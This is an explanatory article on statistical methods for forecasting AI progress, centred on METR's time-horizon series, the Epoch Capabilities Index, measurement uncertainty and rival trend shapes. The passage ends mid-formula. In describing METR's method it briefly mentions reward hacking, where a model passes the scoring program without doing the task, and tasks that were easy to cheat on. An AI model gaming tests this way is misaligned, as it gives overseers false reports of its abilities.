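# Forecasting AI Progress with Trend Extrapolation, Bayesian Methods, Machine Learning and Simulation

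## What the four techniques do and what they need

Technology forecasting means estimating how well a technology will perform at a later date, when it will reach a given level, or what will follow from its use. Statistical forecasters base their estimates on measurements, while others rely on expert surveys or written scenarios. For artificial intelligence, the measurements include test scores, the computing power companies use for training, and the length of the tasks a system can finish. Statistical forecasters use four families of technique. Trend extrapolation fits a curve to past measurements and extends it into the future. Bayesian updating revises stated probabilities as new data come in. Machine-learning forecasters are programs that learn patterns from past cases with known outcomes. Simulation repeatedly runs an explicit model of how progress happens, using different inputs.

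### One series, three forecasts

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes a data series that makes a good first example. It tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours in November 2026, doubling about every 3.6 months. A forecaster can ask how long the horizon will be in a year, when it will reach a working month, or what will happen to programmers' employment once it does.

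The level and the date come out of one formula. A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, and its doubling time D is the stretch in which that factor is two. From a starting level y₀, the level after t months is

y(t) = y₀ × 2^(t/D).

With y₀ = 27 hours and D = 3.6 months, a year holds 3.33 doublings, and the horizon reaches about 270 hours. For a date, solve for t. The time needed to reach a threshold c is

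t = D × log₂(c/y₀),

where log₂ counts doublings. A working month of 160 hours lies 2.57 doublings above 27 hours, so the wait is 9.2 months, until late August 2027. Both answers lean heavily on D. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, give about seven months as the doubling time for 2019 to 2025. At that older pace the same 27 hours would grow to only 89 in a year, and the working month would have to wait until May 2028.

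The formula cannot forecast what happens to programmers' jobs, because it has no terms for firms, wages or customers. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people nonetheless post the curve online to suggest that AI may soon replace much of the world's office work. METR warns against this inference in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, because the tasks come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, they suit a newcomer with no knowledge of the project, and most jobs consist of messier work that no program can score. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap by comparing horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times longer. Naam concludes that the charts are wrong,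 but the result is at least as good a reason to forecast AI's effects separately, with their own data.

The trend in chess programs' ratings could be used to predict when one would beat the human world champion, but it had no bearing on what that win would mean. *When Will AI Be Created?* (2013), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a poll at the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship on when the win would happen. One participant named the right year, 1997, while thirteen guessed too early, twenty-eight guessed too late, and one answered "Never". Forecasters who extended the trend in playing strength got the date almost exactly. But the mathematician I. J. Good had written in 1976 that a program of grandmaster strength would bring people "within an ace" of machine ultra-intelligence, and he was wrong.

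Sarma and colleagues distinguish between the first existence of a capability, its deployment in products and workflows, and the onset of measurable effects on society. A researcher who expects artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at human level) by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour before 2045 may therefore both be right. Nobody knows how long the gaps between these stages will last. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into productivity gains across the sector, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. The wording of a survey question alone can also change the answer by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

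### Why forecasters give a distribution

A single date doesn't show how far off the forecaster thinks it might be. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, gave a range as well as a median when she predicted the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. She recalls in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her median was 24 hours, her 20th percentile about 15 and her 80th about 40. The span from 15 to 40 hours is a 60% prediction interval, a range meant to contain a future observation with a stated probability.

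Such a forecast about a level is also a forecast about dates. If Cotra put 20% on a horizon above 40 hours at the year's end, she put 20% on the 40-hour threshold falling before then. In symbols, P(T ≤ t) = P(Y_t ≥ c): the chance that the crossing date T comes by time t equals the chance that the level at t is at least c. (This holds for a record, which can only rise.)

Cotra's range extends 9 hours below the median and 16 above, but it is nearly symmetric on a logarithmic scale, where the distance from 1 to 10 equals the distance from 10 to 100. Her median of 24 hours is 1.6 times the lower figure of 15, and the upper figure of 40 is about 1.7 times the median. Forecasters of growing quantities usually think in ratios and commonly use a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Fitted to Cotra's percentiles, this curve gives about a 30% chance of a horizon above 32 hours and less than a 1% chance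 of one above 100 hours.

In February METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a new model from Anthropic, and by early March Cotra thought her forecast was much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours for December. Her January distribution had given very little probability to values that high, so we can tell how much she changed her mind, which a single estimate of "24 hours" would not have shown. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her January median. METR obtained it on newer and harder tasks, so the comparison is loose, but on this evidence her first forecast looks more accurate than the correction.

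METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 also had a range, a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. This interval reflects uncertainty in measuring an existing model, which arose because the test had few tasks long enough to challenge it. A prediction interval for the *next* model would have to include that measurement error as well as uncertainty about the trend and the variation of individual models around it.

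Exponential growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. An error that multiplies every measurement by the same factor shifts the whole line up or down without changing its slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, found roughly this pattern. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis, but the horizons were less certain. A systematic error in the human completion times, as large as the spread between one person and another, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that factor shifts the date of any threshold by a little over four months.

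### What goes in and what comes out

**Trend extrapolation** needs the least input of the four techniques. A forecaster supplies dated measurements and a type of curve, and gets a level for any future date or a date for any level. The method assumes that the process that produced the past measurements will continue as before, which is not always true. When Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, looked for a change of pace in measured capabilities, it found acceleration on three metrics, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. A single straight line fitted to both the slow and fast years would underestimate the current pace. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up at all on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

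**Bayesian updating** starts with a prior, the probabilities a forecaster assigns to rival hypotheses before seeing the data. It also needs a model of the data, which gives each hypothesis a likelihood, the probability of the observed data if that hypothesis were true. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by its likelihood, then rescales the products to sum to one, giving the posterior probabilities.

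Take invented numbers. A forecaster gives 70% to a seven-month doubling time and 30% to a four-month one. A new model then arrives with a surprisingly long horizon, a jump that the forecaster considers 20% likely under the slow trend and 60% likely under the fast one. The posterior probability of the fast trend is

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.18 / 0.32 ≈ 56%.

One observation has nearly doubled it. But this forecaster can never conclude that progress has stalled, because a stall was not on the list of hypotheses, and a hypothesis with a prior of zero keeps a posterior of zero whatever the evidence. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, suspects that the true hypothesis is often missing from such lists in AI, citing how few observers foresaw the rise of large language models. He does not think this is a reason to drop probabilities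 in favour of scenario planning, which may require even more assumptions about how events will unfold.

**Machine-learning forecasters** need many comparable past cases, each pairing facts known at the time with the outcome that followed. A program adjusts its internal numbers until it can predict the outcomes from the facts, then does the same for a new case. This works well for forecasting tomorrow's electricity demand, because there are records of thousands of past days. AI progress provides far less data, since it has a single history, a few dozen leading models and no past arrival of AGI. One way around the shortage is to ask a large language model, which has already trained on a vast body of text, and to judge it on many kinds of questions. Sarma and colleagues describe one such test, ForecastBench, which compares language models with skilled human forecasters on questions about politics,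 finance and other subjects.

**Simulation** can work with few past cases if the forecaster can write equations for how progress happens, such as how fast algorithms improve when more researchers work on them. The forecaster gives each uncertain number in the equations a probability distribution. The computer then draws a random value from each distribution, runs the equations, records the result and repeats this thousands of times (a Monte Carlo simulation). The sorted results give the percentiles of the forecast.

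The formula for exponential growth can serve as a toy model. Suppose three random draws for the doubling time are 3, 4 and 6 months. Starting from 27 hours, the horizons after a year are 432, 216 and 108 hours, which average 252. Putting the average doubling time of 4.33 months into the formula gives only 184. Fast draws raise the average far more than slow draws lower it, and a forecaster who runs the model once on best guesses misses this. Random draws cannot repair a wrong equation, because even a million of them only give a smooth picture of what the equation implies. The choice of inputs can matter just as much. Sarma and colleagues found that in Tom Davidson's well-known simulation of AI speeding up AI research, uncertain guesses about how much of the research AI can automate dominate the output.

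Forecasters often mix these techniques. Cotra's January forecast started from an extrapolation, which gave somewhat less than 20 hours, and she raised it to 24 because growth might have sped up recently. Her adjustment was close to Bayesian reasoning, but made by judgment instead of calculation. A more formal forecast may estimate a doubling time with Bayes' rule and then feed draws from the posterior into a simulation.

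### Fitting the past and predicting the unseen

All four techniques can match the past and still fail to predict the future. A curve with enough adjustable parameters will pass through every recorded point, including flukes. METR found that an exponential fits its horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola does. METR did not fit a logistic curve, an S-shape that levels off at a ceiling, because the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. The two curves can therefore both match the data so far and give very different forecasts.

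The remedy is to test a method on data it did not use. In cross-validation, an analyst hides part of the data, fits the model to the rest, scores its predictions for the hidden part, and repeats this with other parts hidden. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, did this for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, using scoring rules that reward honest probabilities, and produced horizon estimates that scored better than those from METR's method. This tests estimates for existing systems. To test a claim about next year, the analyst should hide the latest data, as in a hindcast, where the forecaster uses only what was available up to some past date and compares the forecast with what followed.

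### From Moore's law to measured AI trends

Modern trend extrapolation owes much to Moore's law, the 1965 observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a regular pace. Writers such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil extended the hardware curve to the point where an ordinary computer would match the brain, and expected human-level AI to follow. Vernor Vinge, who had reasoned similarly in 1993, conceded ten years later that the hardware might arrive without the software. In a 2013 essay, MIRI could identify no software trend as robust as Moore's law, except possibly in chess.

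In 2020 Cotra combined projections of available computing power with estimates of how much a brain-like system would need. Her median date for AI that transforms the economy was about 2050, which she revised two years later to about 2040. A newer approach is to measure what AI systems can do and extrapolate from that. METR introduced its time horizon metric in March 2025, and Epoch AI maintains data series on computing power and benchmark scores.

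Sarma and colleagues sort current methods of forecasting AGI into expert surveys, crowd forecasts and prediction markets, models based on computing power, and the extrapolation of measured trends. Language models drafted most of their text, under the direction of RAND staff who checked it. They say trend extrapolation is grounded in observable data but cannot foresee a breakthrough or a plateau. They also criticize the field because few outsiders have tried to reproduce its influential models or find where they fail, and because nobody has a track record on AGI, since no AGI forecast has yet reached its target date. Forecasters can build a record by predicting next year's benchmark scores, which can soon be checked against results.

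## Choosing a measure of progress and checking the data

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks, and its score is usually the percentage a model gets right. Many scores with known dates are available, which makes it easy to fit a trend, but a straight-line trend can exceed the maximum score of 100%. For example, if a model family rises from 60% to 80% in one year, a straight line through those scores reaches 120% two years later.

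The cap also blurs the differences between good models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) reports that most benchmarks stop being useful within years or even months of their release. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both score close to full marks on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, although o3 is more capable. Similarly, GPT-2 and its weaker predecessor would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. One test can therefore compare models from only a short period of AI history. The limits may not be 0% and 100%, since guessing on four-option questions earns 25% on average and mistakes in the answer key can keep a perfect model below full marks.

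Between the limits, equal gains in score need not reflect equal gains in ability. Suppose the chance of success follows the logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability, where x is the model's ability minus the test's difficulty. A model whose ability matches the test's difficulty scores 50%. Raising its ability one unit at a time lifts the score to 73%, 88%, 95% and then 98%, so the gain per unit shrinks from 23 points to 3. A forecaster who looked only at the score would report a slowdown even if ability were rising at a constant rate.

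Two measures are designed to avoid this. METR's time horizon expresses ability in hours of human work, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score.

### How METR builds a time horizon

For most of 2026, METR used a suite of about 230 tasks that took humans from a second to more than 20 hours. The tasks fall into roughly 80 families of similar problems. To time them, METR hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience, gives them the same instructions as the AI, and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people succeed in one hour and four hours, the length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, whereas the ordinary average would be 2.5. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates its length.

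Next, METR runs the AI model on each task several times through a scaffold, which is software that lets the model use tools and work through many steps. A program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Staff then review suspicious passes for reward hacking, in which a model gets a pass from the scoring program without doing the task.

The last step is to fit a curve for each model. METR assumes that the probability of success on a task of length t is

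p = σ(β × (log h − log t)).

A computer searches for the values of h and β that make the recorded passes and failures most probable. It gives each task in a large family less weight, so that twenty near-copies don't count as twenty pieces of evidence. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

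For a model with h = 12 hours and an invented slope of 0.6, the formula gives a 75% chance of success on a two-hour task and an 80% horizon of 1.2 hours. With a slope of 1, the 80% horizon would be three hours, so two models with the same headline figure of 12 hours can differ a good deal in reliability.

The 80% figure is also less independent than it looks, because both horizons come from the same two fitted numbers. In a January 2026 note on the metric's limits, METR points out that better results on very hard tasks can *lower* a model's 80% horizon by changing the fitted slope. Measuring a 99% horizon is infeasible, because it would take about 300 highly varied tasks in every band of length, with almost none of them faulty. Some work is only worth automating at about that level of reliability, and forecasters cannot use this series to predict when it will be automated.

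A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and AI agents usually finish them much faster. An AI's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but METR found that on tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Something other than length makes a task hard for an AI, and the horizon averages over it. The kind of work matters even more. METR found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require using a computer by looking at its screen.

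### How the ECI links benchmarks

Timing people is slow and expensive, and the ECI does without it. It rests on an item response model, a tool from educational testing that can compare pupils who sat different exams. In its basic form,

P(success) = logistic(a × (ability − difficulty)),

where a is the slope, which sets how sharply the item separates weak from strong test-takers. Ho and colleagues treat a whole benchmark as one item. Each model gets an ability, each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope, and the formula predicts the model's percentage score.

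Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks together. Suppose both slopes are 1 and model X scores 88% on an easy benchmark and 50% on a hard one. X's ability then equals the hard benchmark's difficulty and is two units above the easy one's, so the two difficulties are two units apart. Model Y was tested only on the hard benchmark and scored 73%, which puts its ability one unit above X's. Y would therefore score about 95% on the easy benchmark. With enough such overlaps, a chain of benchmarks can connect a model from 2023 to one from 2026 even if they have no benchmark in common.

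Ho and colleagues fitted all these numbers at once to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer, which would have been weakly tied to the rest. Adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, so they had to fix the scale by hand, setting WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Epoch AI publishes the index on a different, equally arbitrary scale, so a value is meaningful only in comparison with other models' values.

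To give the units some meaning, Ho and colleagues matched abilities to METR's horizons, fitting the relationship on about 60% of the shared models and testing it on the rest. Ability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. The conversion puts GPT-5's horizon at about three hours, reasonably close to the 2 hours 17 minutes that METR measured.

Rating each model with one number hides its particular strengths and weaknesses. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while some of Google's Gemini models showed the reverse pattern. When nearly every model scores close to zero on a new benchmark, the scores are weak evidence of how hard it is, and Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty. A high rank on the ECI also does not guarantee useful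 work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None of them, including the two ranked highest on the ECI, met the standard expected of an employee.

The ECI is probably the better series for tracking general progress over a long period, because it covers more models and can add new tests as old ones become too easy. The time horizon suits questions about software work, where a forecaster needs a threshold, such as "a working week", that is meaningful outside the test.

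### Equal multiples of time can be unequal steps

A trend in time horizons is measured in doublings, so a rise from 3 to 30 minutes counts as much as one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Fithian checked whether the two are equivalent by estimating how difficult each of METR's tasks was for AI, based on which systems solved it, and then fitting a flexible curve relating that difficulty to the time the task takes a person. The curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks that take a person half an hour were hardly harder for AI than tasks that take a few minutes, so a model that could do the short ones could soon do the longer ones. The rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours required a much larger gain in ability.

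The flat stretch mostly affects models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for some of these Fithian's estimates fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. It matters less for the overall trend. When Fithian plotted each system's estimated ability without converting it to time, the rescaled result was almost identical to METR's published chart. The straight-line assumption seems to smooth over the flat region, so METR's figures behave like general ability scores expressed in hours. A forecaster can use them to track ability with some confidence, but there is less reason to take a figure like "15 minutes" literally. Whether the line stays straight for tasks longer than 30 hours is unknown, and another flat stretch there would make horizons rise sharply even if the models changed little.

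The definition of success can matter more than any of this. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses METR's data to find the longest tasks on which an AI is more reliable than the human testers, who also fail more often as tasks get longer. This measure doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon for the same models and tests doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. When the human and AI curves of success rate against task length are nearly parallel, a small improvement in the AI moves their crossing point a long way, which may explain much of the difference. A doubling time is hard to interpret if the forecast doesn't say how it defines success.

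### How far off a horizon could be

In March 2026 METR examined which choices in its analysis matter most, and in November ErnestScribbler looked at the human times in more detail. The table gives the effects they found on 50% horizons.

| Change to the data or analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing a different sample of tasks | Often a factor of 2 in either direction | METR |
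| Using other reasonable curves | Down by up to 35% for recent models | METR |
| Using only unpublished tasks | Down 40% for Claude Opus 4.6; usually within 5–10% for others | METR |
| Correcting for noise in human times | Down about 30% for leading models, but anywhere from 0 to 60% is possible | METR |
| Counting failed human attempts | Up 28–47% | ErnestScribbler |
| A systematic error in human times as large as the spread between people | A factor of 2.3 in either direction | ErnestScribbler |

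METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, and a few tasks can change a model's estimated time horizon by hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours on the full suite and 7 hours 11 minutes without the published tasks. Nearly all of the gap came from a handful of machine-learning research problems on which it did far better than its predecessor. METR attributed the gap to the small number of tasks rather than to the model having seen the answers in training, because Anthropic said it had not trained on them and the model does well on other tasks of the same type.

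The choice of curve can make a model's horizon fall when its record improves. When METR changed every failure by Opus 4.6 on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on trivial tasks make the logistic curve slope gently, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures made the curve steeper, which lowered the 50% horizon but almost doubled the 80% horizon.

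The human completion times contain large errors. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are likely to be ones whose lengths were overestimated by chance, which inflates the horizons of the best models. Leaving out failed attempts lowers the horizons. A person who gives up after six hours has shown that the task probably takes longer, but METR excludes such attempts because people often failed for unrelated reasons. These two biases partly cancel, but the extent is unknown.

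Most of these problems have little effect on the trend, as the steady doubling times in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis showed. Errors that grow or shrink with task length are more worrying. If METR assigned its strongest people to its hardest tasks, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the measured growth would be too slow. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data. METR's staff have also pointed out that most of the longer tasks have only estimated times, so a consistent error in those estimates could distort the measurement of how much progress sped up in 2025.

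### What happens near a test's ceiling

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a measured horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the researchers behind the metric wrote in METR's January note that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

The interval comes from a bootstrap, which draws a new set of task families at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, then does the same for the tasks within each family and the attempts at each task. It refits the curve to each new sample, and the middle 95% of the horizons from many such samples form the interval. For Opus 4.5, the upper end is 4.2 times the estimate, while the estimate is only 2.7 times the lower end. A model's failures on long tasks pull its curve down to 50%, so when a random draw includes few of those tasks, the curve stays high and reaches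 50% at a much longer task length.

The obvious solution is to add more long tasks, which METR has done twice. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It also removed or rewrote tasks that were confusing, wrongly scored or easy to cheat on. The changes helped only briefly. In early March Cotra gave an interval for Opus 4.6 that reached 66 hours, and in May METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

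Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November 2026 suite adds more open-ended work and tasks that take people far longer. Progress continued on tasks whose answers a program can check, but models were weaker on those that need judgment. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A long horizon on checkable tasks is therefore a poor guide to work that needs judgment, and Kinniment and colleagues write that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure even as they improve rapidly. The new suite also uses a different set of tasks, so a forecaster can't simply add its horizons to the old series.

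### Gaps in the public record

Costa (2026) identified the problem with joining old and new benchmark versions in an audit titled *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*. Costa had set out to forecast AI milestones from public data but found that the data could not support the analysis. The audit covers 62 AI systems, 12 benchmark versions and 144 dated events, up to 12 August 2026.

One part of it compares the seven systems that METR measured with both its original suite and the January 2026 version. On a logarithmic scale, differences between systems were 1.2 times as large in the new version, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.02 to 1.39. A seven-month doubling time on the old suite would become 5.8 months on the new one. Anyone who appended new measurements to the old series would therefore see an acceleration that came partly from the change of test. However, the comparison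 covers only seven systems, and the interval barely excludes 1, which would mean no change.

Relating capability to computing power is harder because only seven of the 62 systems have both a training compute estimate and a time horizon, although 43 have the first and 26 have the second. The gaps are systematic. All 35 systems with openly released weights have compute estimates but no time horizons, while 19 of the 27 closed systems lack compute estimates, including every closed system from 2026 in the sample. Any trend fitted to the seven therefore describes only the companies and years for which both figures are public.

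The measurements also come from few sources. Costa counted 71 substantive quantitative results, and 52 of them (73%) came from METR's time horizon programme. The results are more concentrated than if two sources had each supplied half. Costa may have counted each system with a horizon twice, since METR reports horizons at both 50% and 80% success and 52 is exactly twice the number of such systems. Counting each system once would lower METR's share to 58%. Costa also chose the 62 systems for a particular purpose and warns that they are not a census. Still, an error in METR's tasks or human completion times would affect more than half of these results, and no other programme has a similarly long record that could reveal it.

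### Checks to run before fitting

Costa and Fithian each list questions to ask about a measure. The following checks for any series are based on those questions and the problems above.

1. State what the number should stand for, and look for evidence from outside the test. For example, OpenAI found that the price paid for a freelance software task, which ought to reflect the hours involved, did not predict whether a model would succeed at it. METR still has no explanation.

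2. If the scale uses an outside yardstick such as human time, plot it against the difficulty for AI. METR found only a weak link between the two for tasks about understanding video, and a time horizon means little there.

3. Count the tasks that the best model still fails and those that the weakest model passes. If either number is small, mark the affected models as uncertain, or leave them out and see whether the slope changes.

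4. Keep versions of a test apart until enough models have taken both. Costa estimates that it would take about 31 shared systems, spread like the existing seven, to detect a 10% distortion between METR's two versions reliably.

5. Try more than one scale. Costa compared six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and on its harder successor MMLU-Pro. With raw percentages, gaps between models were 1.3 times as large on the new test. After a logistic conversion they were about the same size.

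6. Record how the testers ran each model, including its scaffold, the number of attempts and the budget for computation. A larger budget can raise a score when the model itself has not changed.

7. Count independent evidence instead of rows. If repeated attempts at a task were independent, about 60% of METR's sets of attempts would have been all passes or all failures. Fithian found that 83% were, so an eighth attempt adds much less than a new task would.

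8. Save a dated copy of the data and rerun the fit when the publisher corrects it. In March 2026 METR fixed an error in its curve fitting, which cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of older models less.

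## Fitting a trend and choosing its shape

Taking logarithms turns exponential growth into a straight line, which is the easiest trend to fit. Let h be a model's time horizon in hours and t its release date in months. If the horizon doubles every D months, then

log₂ h = a + b × t,

where a sets the height of the line and b is the number of doublings per month, so D = 1/b. The forecaster takes the logarithm of each model's horizon and looks for the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. This is least-squares regression, and the slope it gives is

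b = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)²,

where y stands for log₂ h and a bar marks an average. A point's pull on the slope grows with its distance from the average date, so the oldest and newest models matter most.

A regression line fitted to two points passes through both. METR's longest measured horizon was about one hour in March 2025 and 27 hours in November 2026. Since log₂ 27 is 4.75, the horizon doubled 4.75 times in 20 months, or once every 4.2 months.

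Kinniment and colleagues give a doubling time of 3.6 months instead. A regression uses all the frontier models in the period (the best available when they came out), so it doesn't have to pass through the first and last of them. METR also changed its tasks between the two dates, so the one-hour and 27-hour figures come from different tests. A 3.6-month line that passes through 27 hours in November 2026 gives 34 minutes for March 2025 instead of an hour. For November 2027, it gives 270 hours, against about 195 for the two-point line.

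### Which dates and which models

Moving one end of the window can change the estimated doubling time a great deal. Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours in February 2026, but that estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval that went as low as 5.3 hours. If the true value was 12 hours, the doubling time was 3.1 months from March 2025 to February 2026 and 7.7 months from then to November 2026, a sharp slowdown. If it was 5.3 hours, the doubling times were 4.6 and 3.8 months, a slight speed-up.

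A longer window averages out such flukes but may mix periods with different paces. METR's seven-month doubling time covers 2019 to 2025. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, split up that period and found doubling times of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for the first part of 2025, against 210 days over the long run. METR's original report had already raised the possibility of a three-to-five-month doubling time since 2024, but based on only six models. By early 2026, with more models and a revised set of tasks, *METR Time Horizons* put growth since 2024 at about tenfold a year, a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with 3.3-fold a year at the old pace.

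The long-run line also has a weakness, because any line back to 2019 has to combine scores from two suites. METR did not retest models from before 2023 on its January 2026 suite, so their scores come from the old one.

The forecaster must also decide which models to include. Most forecasters keep only those that beat every earlier model on release, because the question is usually how good the best AI will be, and including small, cheap models would lower the trend line. But a series of record-holders can bend upward even if no company has started improving faster. Suppose two companies each improve along a straight line on the log scale, and the one with the steeper line starts behind. The record follows the leader's line until the other company overtakes it, and then follows the steeper line.

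Totals behave in a similar way, as Todd points out for AI companies' revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Suppose one company earns $10 billion and triples its revenue each year, while another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold each year. Their combined revenue grows 3.6-fold in the first year, 4.8-fold in the second and 6.7-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed. It is worth fitting each company separately to check for an acceleration before trying to explain it.

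### What "times more capable" can mean

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, extrapolate METR's data much further than most forecasters would. They fit a seven-month doubling time to time horizons at 80% success for 2019 to 2025 and extend the trend to 2030, when they expect AI to be "roughly 5000 times more capable than GPT-4" and 200 times more capable than GPT-5.

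The arithmetic is correct, since a 5,000-fold increase is 12.3 doublings, which take a little over seven years. But it is the length of software tasks that doubles, and capability has no natural zero from which to count multiples. For example, GPT-5 scores 1.7 times as high as GPT-4 on the ECI scale of Ho and colleagues, but the scale's zero is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every score would cut the ratio to 1.1.

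The fit supports the narrower statement that, if the pace of 2019 to 2025 holds until 2030, AI will complete software tasks 5,000 times as long as GPT-4 could, at the same 80% success rate. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks. Even within software, "5,000 times" is hard to interpret, because Fithian found that equal multiples of task length can require very unequal gains in ability.

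### Four shapes and their causes

A straight line on the log scale is only one possible shape for the trend. The table shows the horizon each shape gives after one and two years, starting from 27 hours. Apart from the 27 hours and the doubling times of 3.6 and seven months, the settings are invented.

| Shape | What it assumes about causes | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, doubling every 3.6 months | Research effort and computing power grow fast enough to offset the rising difficulty of new ideas | 270 hours | 2,700 hours |
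| Superexponential, each doubling 10% quicker than the last | Progress feeds back into itself, for example because AI speeds up AI research | 390 hours | 37,000 hours |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 100 hours | Something runs out, such as data, money or the potential of a training method | 79 hours | 97 hours |
| Line with a break, back to doubling every seven months | A particular event changes the pace, which then stays constant | 89 hours | 290 hours |

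The exponential and superexponential forecasts are still fairly close after a year, but by the second year they differ by a factor of nearly 14. In the superexponential row, infinitely many doublings fit into 36 months, because 3.6 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 36. The formula therefore gives an infinite horizon in November 2029, so it must stop describing the world some time before then.

Extrapolating an exponential trend in AI progress assumes that research inputs will keep growing fast enough to sustain it. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that this growth is needed because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Before AI gave much help, companies compensated by increasing both their workforce and their computing power at roughly exponential rates. If growth in either input slowed, progress would fall below the exponential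 trend. Sustaining a new, faster exponential without faster growth in computing power would require the research workforce to grow faster than before. Companies can't hire at that rate, so AI's contribution would have to keep increasing to sustain the trend.

A forecaster who adds a break to a trend line should be able to say what caused it and when. The usual candidate is the arrival in late 2024 of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem step by step before answering. Much of that training is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and successful ones are rewarded. The arrival of these models is a reason to expect further acceleration only if it started a feedback loop, rather than shifting AI progress onto a steeper line once.

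### An S-curve fitted to METR's data

In February 2026 Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data support a plateau at least as well as continued exponential growth. They took 15 models that had been the best of their time, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025, and fitted

h = γ × σ(δ₁ × t + δ₂),

where σ is the logistic function and γ is the ceiling. An S-curve of this type is steepest at its inflection point, halfway to the ceiling, and slows from then on. Their fit put that point at 6 June 2025, already in the past.

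They also proposed a model with a story about causes:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning).

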